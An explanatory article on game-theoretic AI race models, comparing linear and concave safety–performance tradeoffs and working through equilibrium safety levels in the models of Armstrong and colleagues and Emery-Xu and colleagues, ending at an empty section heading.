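# Linear and concave safety–capability tradeoffs in AI race models: when developers choose full safety, none, or something in between

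## What are developers trading off, and what makes a tradeoff linear or concave?

An AI race model uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to describe two or more developers competing to be first with a powerful AI system. The developers may be companies or states, and each decides how careful to be. Precautions slow a developer down, so skipping them makes it more likely to win but also more likely to build something that causes a disaster. Researchers use these models to work out how careful developers would be when each takes its rivals' choices into account.

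The usual starting point for models of AI races is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which later authors have extended. The tradeoff between safety and speed is older than AI. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recall that Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the American government to delay the work for more calculations and tests. The danger turned out to be improbable, but they argue that the government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

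### Safety, performance and the frontier

A developer's safety level, s, is the probability that its system causes no disaster. It ranges from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), so s = 0.9 means a one in ten chance of disaster. Performance, p, is whatever determines the developer's chance of winning the race, and it falls as s rises.

Safety work can hold back capability because checks and staged releases take time, and computing power spent on making a system safe can't be used to make it stronger. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that buy computing power and split it between safety and capability. They borrow the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying a system that respects human values instead of an equally capable one that does not.

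Some kinds of safety carry no such tax. A reader of Dafoe's essay *AI Governance* (2020) objected that competition often rewards safety, since people pay more for safe cars and baby products. Dafoe agreed that competition will supply safety where it helps a product win, and suggested keeping the word for the residual, the parts of safety that do not improve performance. In the same way, s here covers only the residual, such as a month of testing that no customer will notice, while safety features that help sell the product, such as a car's brakes, count toward p.

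The frontier is the curve showing the highest performance attainable at each safety level. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of one race model with the political scientist Robert Trager, plots it this way. Developers must trade safety against performance only on the frontier, since a developer below it could become safer without losing performance. Real developers may well be below it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that developers do not necessarily choose precautions by cost efficiency, the safety gained for each unit of cost, as the usual picture assumes.

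### Straight and bowed frontiers

One formula gives both shapes:

p = 1 − s^ρ

With no precautions performance is 1, and with full precautions it is 0. The exponent ρ, the curvature, decides what happens in between.

The tradeoff is linear when ρ = 1. On a graph with safety on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the frontier is then a straight line from the top left to the bottom right. Each 0.1 increase in safety lowers performance by 0.1, whether the developer starts at s = 0 or s = 0.9.

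With ρ = 2 the curve has the same endpoints as the straight line, but it is almost flat at first and then falls more and more steeply. The developer at s = 0.5 now loses only 0.25 of performance, and the one at s = 0.9 loses 0.81. The first tenth of safety reduces performance by 0.01, and the last tenth reduces it by 0.19. Each further bit of safety reduces performance by less than on the straight line up to s = 0.5, and by more after that. This curve is concave, which means that a straight line joining any two points on it never rises above it. A straight line also meets that definition, but "concave" here refers only to curves that bend. An exponent below 1 would give the opposite shape, in which the first precautions reduce performance the most.

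Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both use a linear frontier. In each model, a developer's performance equals its capability, which is fixed by its talent, money and machines, minus its safety level. More capability shifts the line up without changing its slope. Neither group measured the tradeoff to establish that it is linear. Subtraction is the simplest form to write down, and whether each added unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount in practice is an empirical question.

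### From performance to a chance of winning

A race model also needs a rule that turns the developers' performances into probabilities of winning. Economists call it a contest success function. The simplest rule hands victory to the best performer with certainty, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave room for luck and use the logistic form. For two developers:

probability that developer 1 wins = e^(m·p₁) / (e^(m·p₁) + e^(m·p₂))

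Only the difference between p₁ and p₂ matters in this formula. If the two are equal, each developer wins half the time. The number m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. A lead of 0.1 raises the leader's chance from 50% to about 52% when m = 1, about 73% when m = 10, and more than 99% when m = 50. When m = 0, performance has no effect and each developer has a 50% chance. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when developing a technology requires searching through many ideas that may not work, and high decisiveness when the technology is a further version of an existing one.

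Jensen and colleagues replace the logistic form with a ratio form, in which a developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total of all developers' performances. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two forms for contests in general, from battles to lawsuits. Under the ratio form, a side that commits no effort is certain to lose to any opponent that commits some, whereas under the logistic form it still has some chance of winning. The logistic form also makes extra effort raise a side's chance most when both sides commit equal effort.

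That last property is related to Dafoe's proposal, in the same discussion, to think of competitive pressure as the slope of a competitor's winning probability plotted against its investment in winning, with the other side's investment held fixed. The slope is zero in a lottery, where nothing a player does changes the odds, and for a competitor so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It can be steep when the two are close. For the logistic rule, the slope is m × P × (1 − P), where P is the developer's current chance of winning. In an even race between two developers, it equals m/4.

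### Nash equilibrium

Each developer's best safety level depends on what the other does, so a model needs a way to determine where the two will settle. The standard one is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a game small enough to solve by hand. Two developers each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each can expect 59 points. If only one is safe, it gets 5.4 and the unsafe one gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster. If both are unsafe, each gets 68 if it avoids disaster. A disaster leaves an unsafe developer with nothing, so the risk of disaster scales down the 121.6 and the 68. The table gives one developer's expected points at three levels of risk.

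| Risk of disaster for an unsafe developer | Rival safe: be safe | Rival safe: be unsafe | Rival unsafe: be safe | Rival unsafe: be unsafe | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 | 85.1 | 5.4 | 47.6 | both unsafe |
| 70% | 59 | 36.5 | 5.4 | 20.4 | both safe, or both unsafe |
| 95% | 59 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 | both safe |

At a risk of 30%, being unsafe gives a developer more points whatever its rival does. The stable outcome is therefore for both to be unsafe with 47.6 points each, although each would get 59 if both were safe. At 70%, a developer does best by matching its rival, so both being safe and both being unsafe are stable outcomes. The best choices change at risks of about 51.5% and 92.1%.

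Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, compare the case of two equilibria to a pair of friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, and the theory does not predict which one they will pick. Armstrong and colleagues describe how developers might reach an equilibrium through a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others' trimming, until no team gains from trimming further.

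### Four things "tighter competition" can mean

"Tighter competition", which is often said to reduce safety, can mean at least four changes, and these act through different parts of the model.

Adding rivals can raise or lower competitive pressure, depending on how it is measured. Suppose identical developers compete under the logistic rule. With two developers, each has a 50% chance of winning and the slope of that chance is 0.25m. With five, each has a 20% chance and the slope is 0.16m, so pressure is lower by Dafoe's measure. But the slope divided by the developer's chance of winning rises from 0.5m to 0.8m. This ratio is the better guide in models where only the winner's system can cause a disaster, because a developer's own recklessness can do harm there only if it wins. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add danger. The exception is when each team knows only its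 own capability, in which case more teams can reduce risk if capability matters enough.

Higher decisiveness means that each gain in performance raises the probability of winning by more, while the set of competitors stays the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most conditions. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* describes the underlying idea in plainer terms. A competition over performance is more intense the more performance matters to winning, and a contest with a randomly chosen winner is not a performance competition at all.

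Competition also tightens when the capability gap between leader and laggard shrinks. With m = 10 and two developers exactly level, an extra 0.01 of performance adds about 2.5 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. If one is ahead by 0.5, the same 0.01 adds less than a tenth of a point to either side's chance. Close races are often more dangerous, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this depends on how hostile the competitors are. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety while behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

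The remaining meaning is hostility itself, which race modellers call enmity, e. It measures how much a developer loses when a rival wins safely. If a developer's own safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. With e = 0 the developer does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity changes how much winning is worth, but not the slope of the winning probability. If both developers have a safety level of 0.8, winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 × e, which is 0.4 when e = 0.5 and 0 when e = 0. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, lower enmity always reduces the risk.

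### The claim about corners

A developer free to pick any safety level from 0 to 1 may make a corner choice, meaning full safety or none, or an interior choice, meaning partial safety. The distinction only makes sense when the whole range is available. Roussel and colleagues let each state either pause completely (s = 1) or race at a fixed safety level of 0.85, reasoning that governments decide this way, so their model cannot show whether any state would have preferred a level in between.

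A common claim is that a linear tradeoff drives developers to full safety or none, while a concave one leads them to partial safety. The reasoning is that on a straight frontier, each unit of safety takes away the same amount of capability, so a developer that finds the first unit worthwhile should find the last one worthwhile too. On a concave frontier, the first units take away little capability and the last units take away a lot, so both ends look unattractive. For example, with m = 10, if two equally capable developers are both at full safety and one drops to s = 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% on the straight frontier and to 87% on the curve with ρ = 2. If both are at zero safety and one moves up to s = 0.1, its chance falls to 27% on the straight frontier but only to about 48% on the curve.

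Hirshleifer proved something close to this in 1989, for contests that don't involve safety. His two contestants bear the cost of their own effort and value the prize differently. Under the logistic rule, an extra unit of effort by either contestant shifts the odds by the same amount. If every unit also costs the same, the last unit can't be exactly worth its cost to both, so no equilibrium has them settling at different intermediate efforts. In his example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100; the first commits about 66 units and the second commits none, which leaves it a 7% chance of winning. If each additional unit costs more than the last, an intermediate equilibrium becomes possible, though Hirshleifer notes that the outcome can still be a corner, depending on the numbers.

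The claim therefore needs testing before anyone applies it to AI developers. It considers how much capability a developer gives up for each unit of safety, but leaves out how much that unit is worth to the developer, which need not stay constant either. Armstrong and colleagues' model already casts doubt on the claim, because its frontier is a straight line and yet the teams often choose partial safety.

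## Why does a linear tradeoff push a single developer to full safety or none?

A developer with no rivals still has to weigh safety against performance, because a more capable system earns more and a more dangerous one may do more damage. Leaving rivals out makes the claim about corners easier to check, and the reasoning carries over in part to the harder question of how abruptly safety falls as competition tightens. Suppose the developer picks the safety level that makes this sum as large as possible:

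w·s + v·p

The weight w is the value of going from no safety to full safety, and v is the value of going from no performance to full performance. Suppose a disaster would cost a hypothetical developer $10 billion, and full performance would earn it $9 billion more than none, so w = 10 and v = 9. Its expected loss from a disaster is $10 billion × (1 − s), so each extra 0.1 of safety saves it $1 billion on average. The payoff is additive because the developer pays for a disaster separately and keeps its earnings.

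The ratio w/v is the most performance the developer will give up for one more unit of safety. Redwood Research similarly describes developers as having a limited willingness to sacrifice usefulness for safety.

### A straight frontier

When ρ = 1, performance is 1 − s, and the sum becomes:

w·s + v·(1 − s) = v + (w − v)·s

Each extra unit of safety adds w − v to the developer's total, whatever the current level of safety. With w = 10 and v = 9, every tenth of safety saves $1 billion and costs $0.9 billion in earnings, so the developer keeps adding safety until s = 1. If v rises to 11, every tenth costs $1.1 billion and still saves only $1 billion, so the developer chooses s = 0. Partial safety is as good as either extreme only when v equals w, because every level then gives the same total.

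Economists teach this result with perfect substitutes, which are goods that a shopper will exchange at a fixed rate. In Oregon State University's *Consumer Choice*, a shopper likes Coke and Pepsi equally, Coke costs $1, and Pepsi costs $1.50. With $6, the shopper can buy six Cokes, four Pepsis, or five drinks by spending $3 on each. Every dollar moved from Pepsi to Coke buys an extra third of a drink, so the shopper buys only Coke. Varian (2010), in *Choice*, gives the same answer and notes that when the two prices are equal, every bundle that uses up the budget is equally good. The developer's frontier, s + p = 1, works like the budget line of a shopper with $1 to spend on two goods that cost $1 each, and w and v are the shopper's tastes.

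The argument for a corner on a straight frontier also relies on the chooser valuing each unit of both goods at a constant rate. Oregon State University also solves the problem for a shopper with the same straight budget line whose satisfaction comes from multiplying the amounts of the two goods. Having none of either good would reduce satisfaction to zero, so this shopper buys some of both and, if both matter equally, spends half the budget on each, whatever the prices. The sum w·s + v·p has constant rates built in, so the argument depends on the assumption that a developer values safety and performance this way.

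### A frontier that bows outward

Trade theory has a close parallel to the curved case. eCampusOntario's *Comparative Advantage and the Standard Trade Model* describes a country that can make 80 units of one good, 40 of another, or any mixture along the straight line between them. If the two goods exchange one for one on the world market, the country does best to make only the first. According to the chapter, complete specialisation is unlikely in practice because a country gives up more of the other good for each extra unit of the first, which turns the straight line into a concave curve.

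The developer's costs rise in the same way when ρ is above 1. Take ρ = 2, with w = 10 and v = 9 as before. The first tenth of safety saves $1 billion and costs only $0.09 billion. The tenth between s = 0.5 and s = 0.6 costs $0.99 billion, which is still just worth paying. The next tenth costs $1.17 billion, and the developer would rather keep the money. Its best level is somewhere above 0.5, and calculus finds the exact point. The total is now w·s + v·(1 − s^ρ), and its slope, the rate at which it changes as s rises, is:

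w − vρ·s^(ρ−1)

Setting this to zero gives the first-order condition, w = vρ·s^(ρ−1). On the left is the gain from a little more safety, and on the right is the value of the performance lost. Solving for s, and remembering that safety can't go above 1, gives:

s = min{1, (w/(vρ))^(1/(ρ−1))}

In the example, 10 = 18s, so s is about 0.56.

A safety level between the ends can be best only if the slope there is zero, because otherwise a small step up or down would raise the total. Princeton University's *Optimization* (2003) points out that this test changes at the ends, where a step is possible in only one direction. The slope may be positive at s = 1, since no more safety is available, and negative at s = 0. On the straight frontier the slope is w − v everywhere, so unless v equals w, it is never zero and only the ends can pass the test.

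When ρ is above 1, a level where the slope is zero is the developer's best choice because the total is concave. The term w·s is a straight line and v·(1 − s^ρ) bends downward, so their sum bends downward too. Without concavity, a zero slope could mark a minimum instead. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory* explains this with tangents, the straight lines that touch a curve at a point. No part of a concave curve lies above any of its tangents, so where the tangent is level, nothing on the curve is higher.

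When ρ is above 1, the formula always gives some safety, however large v becomes, because the first small increase in safety barely reduces performance. The developer chooses full safety when v/w is 1/ρ or less, which for ρ = 2 means that safety is worth at least twice as much as performance. So a concave frontier leads to partial safety only when v/w is above 1/ρ.

Other concave frontiers can lead a developer to choose either full safety or none, depending on v and w. On p = 1 − (s + s²)/2, which also falls from 1 to 0, even the first units of safety noticeably reduce p. The developer chooses no safety if v is at least twice w, full safety if v is at most two thirds of w, and partial safety between those limits.

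### How far safety moves when the stakes change

If the value of performance rises from $9 billion to $11 billion while the cost of a disaster stays at $10 billion, v/w rises from 0.9 to 1.1. On the straight frontier, safety falls from 1 to 0. With ρ = 2, it falls only from 0.56 to 0.45. With ρ = 1.1, the frontier is concave and the developer ends up at partial safety, but safety still falls from 1 to about 0.15.

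The size of the response follows from the formula. Wherever safety is below 1, a rise of 1% in v/w changes it by about −1/(ρ−1) percent. Economists call this ratio of percentage changes an elasticity. To derive it, take logarithms of the solution:

log s = −(1/(ρ−1)) × [log(v/w) + log ρ]

The coefficient on log(v/w) is the elasticity. It is −1 when ρ = 2 and −10 when ρ = 1.1, and its magnitude grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The last column of the table gives the factor by which v/w must rise, from the point where safety first starts to fall below 1, to bring safety down to 0.1.

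| Curvature ρ | Elasticity | Safety at v/w = 0.9 | Safety at v/w = 1 | Safety at v/w = 1.1 | Rise in v/w that takes safety from 1 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (a jump) | 1 | any level | 0 | any rise past v = w |
| 1.01 | −100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00003 | 1.02 times |
| 1.1 | −10 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 1.26 times |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 3.2 times |
| 2 | −1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10 times |
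| 3 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 100 times |

A nearly straight frontier behaves almost like a straight one. At ρ = 1.01 and v/w = 1.1, the developer chooses partial safety, but its safety level is 0.00003, which is effectively none. The amount of curvature matters more than the common distinction between linear and concave frontiers.

A slightly concave tradeoff can be hard to distinguish from a linear one. With performance measured from 0 to 1, the curve with ρ = 1.1 is never more than 0.035 above the straight line. With ρ = 1.5, the largest gap is about 0.15. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that developers measure the tradeoff between safety and performance for each design choice, in a setting as close to real deployment as possible. Measurements accurate to within 0.1 could distinguish ρ = 1.5 from a straight line, but not ρ = 1.1.

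When ρ is near 1, the developer also gains little money from the large swings in safety that the formula predicts. With ρ = 1.1 and v = 11, its best safety level, 0.15, gives it a total of $11.13 billion, against $11 billion for no safety and $10.87 billion for s = 0.5. A modest cost that the formula leaves out, such as a fine or a few resignations, could keep safety at 0.5. With ρ = 2, the best level gives $13.27 billion, over $2 billion more than no safety. The formula predicts behaviour better when the frontier bends strongly, because a developer that strays far from the predicted level then loses much more money.

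### A frontier that bows inward

When ρ is below 1, each added precaution lowers performance less than the one before. With ρ = 0.5, the first tenth of safety lowers performance by 0.32 and the last tenth by only 0.05. At w = 10 and v = 9, either tenth saves the developer $1 billion, but the first costs it $2.85 billion in earnings and the last only $0.46 billion. A developer that has already adopted most of the precautions should therefore adopt the rest.

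The total still has a flat point, at s of about 0.2, but this is now a minimum because the total curves upward. The total there is $6.98 billion, compared with $9 billion at no safety and $10 billion at full safety. The developer therefore does best with full safety if w is larger than v, and with no safety if v is larger. The switch happens at v = w, as it does on the straight frontier, but here the two ends tie at that point and everything between them is worse.

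Osborne gives an example of a firm whose output is the square root of its input. Each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before, and an intermediate amount is most profitable. In his second example, output is the square of the input. Profit is then lowest at the point where the profit curve is flat, so the firm should use either no input or as much as it can get. Varian similarly warns that, for shoppers with unusual tastes, the point where the budget line just touches a curve of equal satisfaction may not be the best one they can afford.

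No values of w and v will make the developer choose partial safety on this frontier, even though every point on it is efficient, meaning that the developer can't gain safety without losing performance. This is a known weakness of adding up weighted goals in research on problems with several goals. *ParetoChat* (2026), a chat interface for such problems, calls the efficient points that no weights can reach "unsupported". *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, shows that changing the weights reaches every point on one shape of curve but only the extremes of another, which it labels concave. The textbook minimises its goals where the developer maximises, so its concave curve is the one that bows inward here.

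A developer that changes its precautions a little at a time can also get stuck at the wrong end. If it starts at no safety with w = 10 and v = 9, full safety would be worth $1 billion more, but adding the first tenth would lose it $1.85 billion overall, so it stays where it is. If it instead starts at full safety and v rises to 15, dropping all precautions would be worth $5 billion more. But giving up the last tenth adds only $0.77 billion in earnings and $1 billion in expected damage, so it stays at full safety. Small cuts don't raise its total until v passes 20. On the straight frontier this can't happen, because every small step toward the better end raises the total.

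## Why does the best-known AI race model give partial safety from a linear tradeoff?

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, whereas the single developer in the previous examples is harmed by a disaster but keeps its earnings. This difference in payoffs is enough to produce partial safety from a linear tradeoff.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ. The team then chooses its safety level, s, and its performance is c − s. The team with the highest performance wins for certain. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and it does so with probability 1 − s.

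Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams with e above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution raises its performance by 1. If μ = 10, two randomly chosen teams differ in capability by more than 1 about 81% of the time, so recklessness rarely changes who wins. If μ = 0.1, no team is more than 0.1 ahead in capability, so a team can beat any rival by making a small cut in safety that the rival doesn't match.

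### Safety when no team knows its capability

Armstrong and colleagues begin with a case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They admit that this sounds odd, but think it is close to the real state of AI research. Organisations know their staff and resources, but not how hard advanced AI is to build or which approach will work.

The n teams are in the same position, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. To find that level, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others keep theirs fixed.

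The cut helps only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. That happens with probability of about ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is then worth s to the team, because its system works safely with probability s. Losing would have been worth (1 − e)·s. The difference is e·s, so the expected gain from the cut is:

(ε/μ) × e·s

The cut hurts the team if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case, its system's chance of causing a disaster rises by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

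If the gain were larger than the loss, the team would cut further, and if it were smaller, the team would add safety. At the equilibrium they are equal, so e·s/μ = 1/n. Solving for s, and remembering that it can't exceed 1, gives:

s = min{1, μ/(en)}

With μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, teams choose full safety in a race of two, 0.67 in a race of three, 0.5 in a race of four and 0.4 in a race of five. The probability of disaster rises from 0 with two teams to 33% with three, 50% with four and 60% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, teams choose full safety in races of up to four and 0.8 in a race of five.

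The tradeoff here is linear, since each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. Yet the teams choose partial safety whenever μ is above 0 but less than en, and full safety once μ reaches en. Safety falls toward 0 as μ does, and Armstrong and colleagues note that around μ = 0 the only equilibrium is to take no precautions.

### Why the teams stop cutting before zero

With four teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, a team loses 0.25 in expected payoff for each unit of safety it gives up, because it would have won anyway a quarter of the time. That loss is the same at every safety level, but the gain per unit is s/2, which rises with the teams' current safety level, s.

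If all four teams are at full safety, the gain from cutting safety is 0.5, and each team wants to cut. At s = 0.75 the gain has fallen to 0.375, which still exceeds the loss. At s = 0.5 the gain equals the loss and the cutting stops. At s = 0.25 the gain is only 0.125, and a team would do better by adding safety. Each round of cuts makes a win more likely to end in disaster, which makes winning less valuable and weakens the motive for the next round.

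Zero safety can't be an equilibrium in this race for the same reason. If every team took no precautions, whoever won would cause a disaster and every team would get nothing. A team that added a little safety would still have some chance of winning, and its win would be worth something.

A payoff of this kind is multiplicative, because the value of winning is multiplied by the safety level. The simplest example has one developer whose chance of winning is 1 − s and whose prize, worth 1, survives with probability s. Its expected payoff is:

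s(1 − s)

| Safety level s | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |

The payoff peaks at s = 0.5 and falls on either side. A developer with no precautions always wins the race but always loses the prize to a disaster, and one with full precautions never wins. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.07 to the payoff, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 adds only 0.01 and from 0.5 to 0.4 subtracts 0.01.

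The developer's payoff multiplies safety and capability, so it is highest with some of both. On a straight frontier, an additive payoff has no such peak between the two extremes.

With a multiplicative payoff, a developer chooses partial safety even on a frontier that bows inward, where a developer with an additive payoff always chooses full safety or none. For example, with ρ = 0.5, the multiplicative payoff is s(1 − √s), which peaks at s of about 0.44.

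Partial safety can still be very low. With μ = 2 and e = 1, fifty teams would choose s = 0.04, which means a 96% chance of disaster. The assumption that the prize disappears in a disaster fits one that ruins everyone, such as the burning atmosphere that Teller feared. It fits less well if a company could survive an accident and keep its customers.

### When teams know more

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. Each team then chooses:

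s = min{1, x/(en − e + 1)}

where x is its own capability. More capable teams are safer, because they are likely to win anyway and have more to lose from a disaster.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that every team sets its safety at a fixed share, k, of its capability. A team with capability x then performs at (1 − k)·x, so the teams' performances are closer together than their capabilities. A cut of ε is therefore enough to overtake a rival whose capability is higher by up to ε/(1 − k). Balancing the gain from a cut against the loss, as before, reduces to:

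k·e·(n − 1) = 1 − k

which gives k = 1/(en − e + 1). With e = 1, this is a half for two teams and a fifth for five.

In the last version, every team knows every capability. The leader's safety then depends on its capability gap over the next team, Δ:

s = min{1, Δ/e}

Here the runner-up could overtake the leader. To match the leader, the runner-up must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing would be worth (1 − e)·s. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose more safety than that, the runner-up would reduce its own and win.

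For example, if Δ = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the runner-up chooses 0.3. The leader takes no precautions only if the two have exactly equal capabilities, which has probability zero when chance sets those capabilities. With e = 1, the runner-up takes no precautions, but this does no harm because it doesn't win.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

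| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row, and the effect is largest with few teams. The ratio between the last two columns grows when capability matters more. With two teams, a disaster is 1.25 times as likely with public knowledge as with private knowledge at μ = 2, and about seven times as likely at μ = 10 (9.7% with public knowledge and 1.3% with private). In the private case, a dangerous winner must have low capability, so all its rivals must too. In the public case, the top two teams only need to have similar capabilities, which is much more likely.

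Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more the teams know, but by their own formulas, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity (e) and μ are both low. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67% if both capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. The abstract of the 2016 journal version is more cautious about whether the results would hold in more realistic models.

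### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the linear frontier and the multiplicative payoff, but they limit the race to two states and replace the certain winner with the logistic rule, so the outcome depends partly on luck.

When decisiveness, m, is very large, luck hardly matters and their results approach those of the original model, which is therefore a limiting case of theirs. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety approaches min{1, Δ/e} and the laggard's approaches (1 − e) times that.

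Their payoff also gives a simple formula for two states that are equally capable and know it. If P is the probability that state 1 wins, its expected payoff is:

s₁·P + (1 − e)·s₂·(1 − P)

Suppose that both states choose s, so P is one half, and state 1 cuts its safety by ε. Under the logistic rule, its chance of winning an even race rises by ε·m/4. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)·s, which is e·s. The gain from the cut is therefore ε·m·e·s/4. The loss is ε/2, because state 1 would have won anyway half of the time. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = 2/(me), and with the upper limit on safety:

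s = min{1, 2/(me)}

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not give this formula, which is derived here from their payoff. They say that, when capabilities are public, the equilibrium has no closed form unless m is infinite. That is true when the two states' capabilities differ, but the equations simplify when they are equal. Neither state would gain from a larger change in its safety level, because the payoff again has a single peak.

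Their formula for states that know no capabilities provides a check. It is:

s = min{1, μ/(2e·[F(μ) − F(0)])}

Here F(μ) − F(0) is the probability that a state's capability, after adding luck, falls between 0 and μ. As μ shrinks to 0, the two states become equally capable and the formula approaches 2/(me). As m grows without limit, luck disappears, the probability approaches 1, and the formula approaches μ/(2e), which is the original result for two teams.

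The table shows the safety level that two equally capable states choose.

| Decisiveness m | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Safety never reaches zero while m is finite. With m = 10 and e = 1, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, whatever safety level both states start from. If both start at full safety, the cut raises the state's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.66. If both start at 0.2, the same cut lowers the payoff from 0.1 to 0.073, because it halves the chance that the prize survives.

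Hirshleifer's contests used the same logistic rule and still led one side to a corner solution, but the value of the prize didn't depend on how hard the contestants fought for it. In these AI races, trying harder to win makes the prize less likely to survive.

### What luck changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capability, or none at all, higher decisiveness (m) always raises the risk of disaster unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher at very large m than at m near 0. In their simulations of the public case, risk rises sharply with m at first, then falls slightly once m is above about 20.

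Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the United States then spent heavily and went ahead with the Trinity test despite Teller's worry. The example fits the model but isn't a strong test of it. Nobody can measure m directly, so they infer it from how much confidence officials expressed, and the war could also explain the hurry.

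Luck also changes the original conclusion about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that states are always at least as safe when they know no capabilities as when they know only their own. But whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on m. They simulate a race with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, where the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% for both public and private knowledge. The race is safer with public capabilities when m is below 6, and with private capabilities when m is above 6.

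The reason is that states respond at different speeds as luck starts to matter more. Two states that know they are equally capable have the strongest motive to skimp on safety, but that motive shrinks in proportion to m, so they add safety quickly as m falls. States that know they are far apart in capability have little reason to skimp. A state that knows only its own low capability can't tell whether its rival is equally capable or far ahead, so it keeps taking risks even when m is lower.

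Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that, when m is infinite, μ must exceed ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e) for public knowledge to be the more dangerous case. This threshold is higher than in the 2013 formulas. At e = 0.9 it is about 2.84, whereas the two risks cross at about 1.44 in the 2013 formulas.

They illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the race for long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They illustrate the danger of public knowledge between close rivals with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch led President Eisenhower to speed up the American programme. Both cases show governments hurrying after learning or guessing where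 a rival stood, but they don't show how much safety those governments gave up.

In a plain-language summary of the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager apply the result to AI companies. They observe that leading laboratories regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety research, which they say contradicts the original model's predictions. They argue that this happened because even moderate uncertainty about the path of development makes a dangerous race unattractive to close rivals. The formula for equal states partly supports this, since at e = 1 it gives full safety up to m = 2, but only 0.4 at m = 5. Spending on safety research is also a poor measure of s, since some of that research helps sell the product. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on any single model, including their own.

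### When the loser's choices matter too

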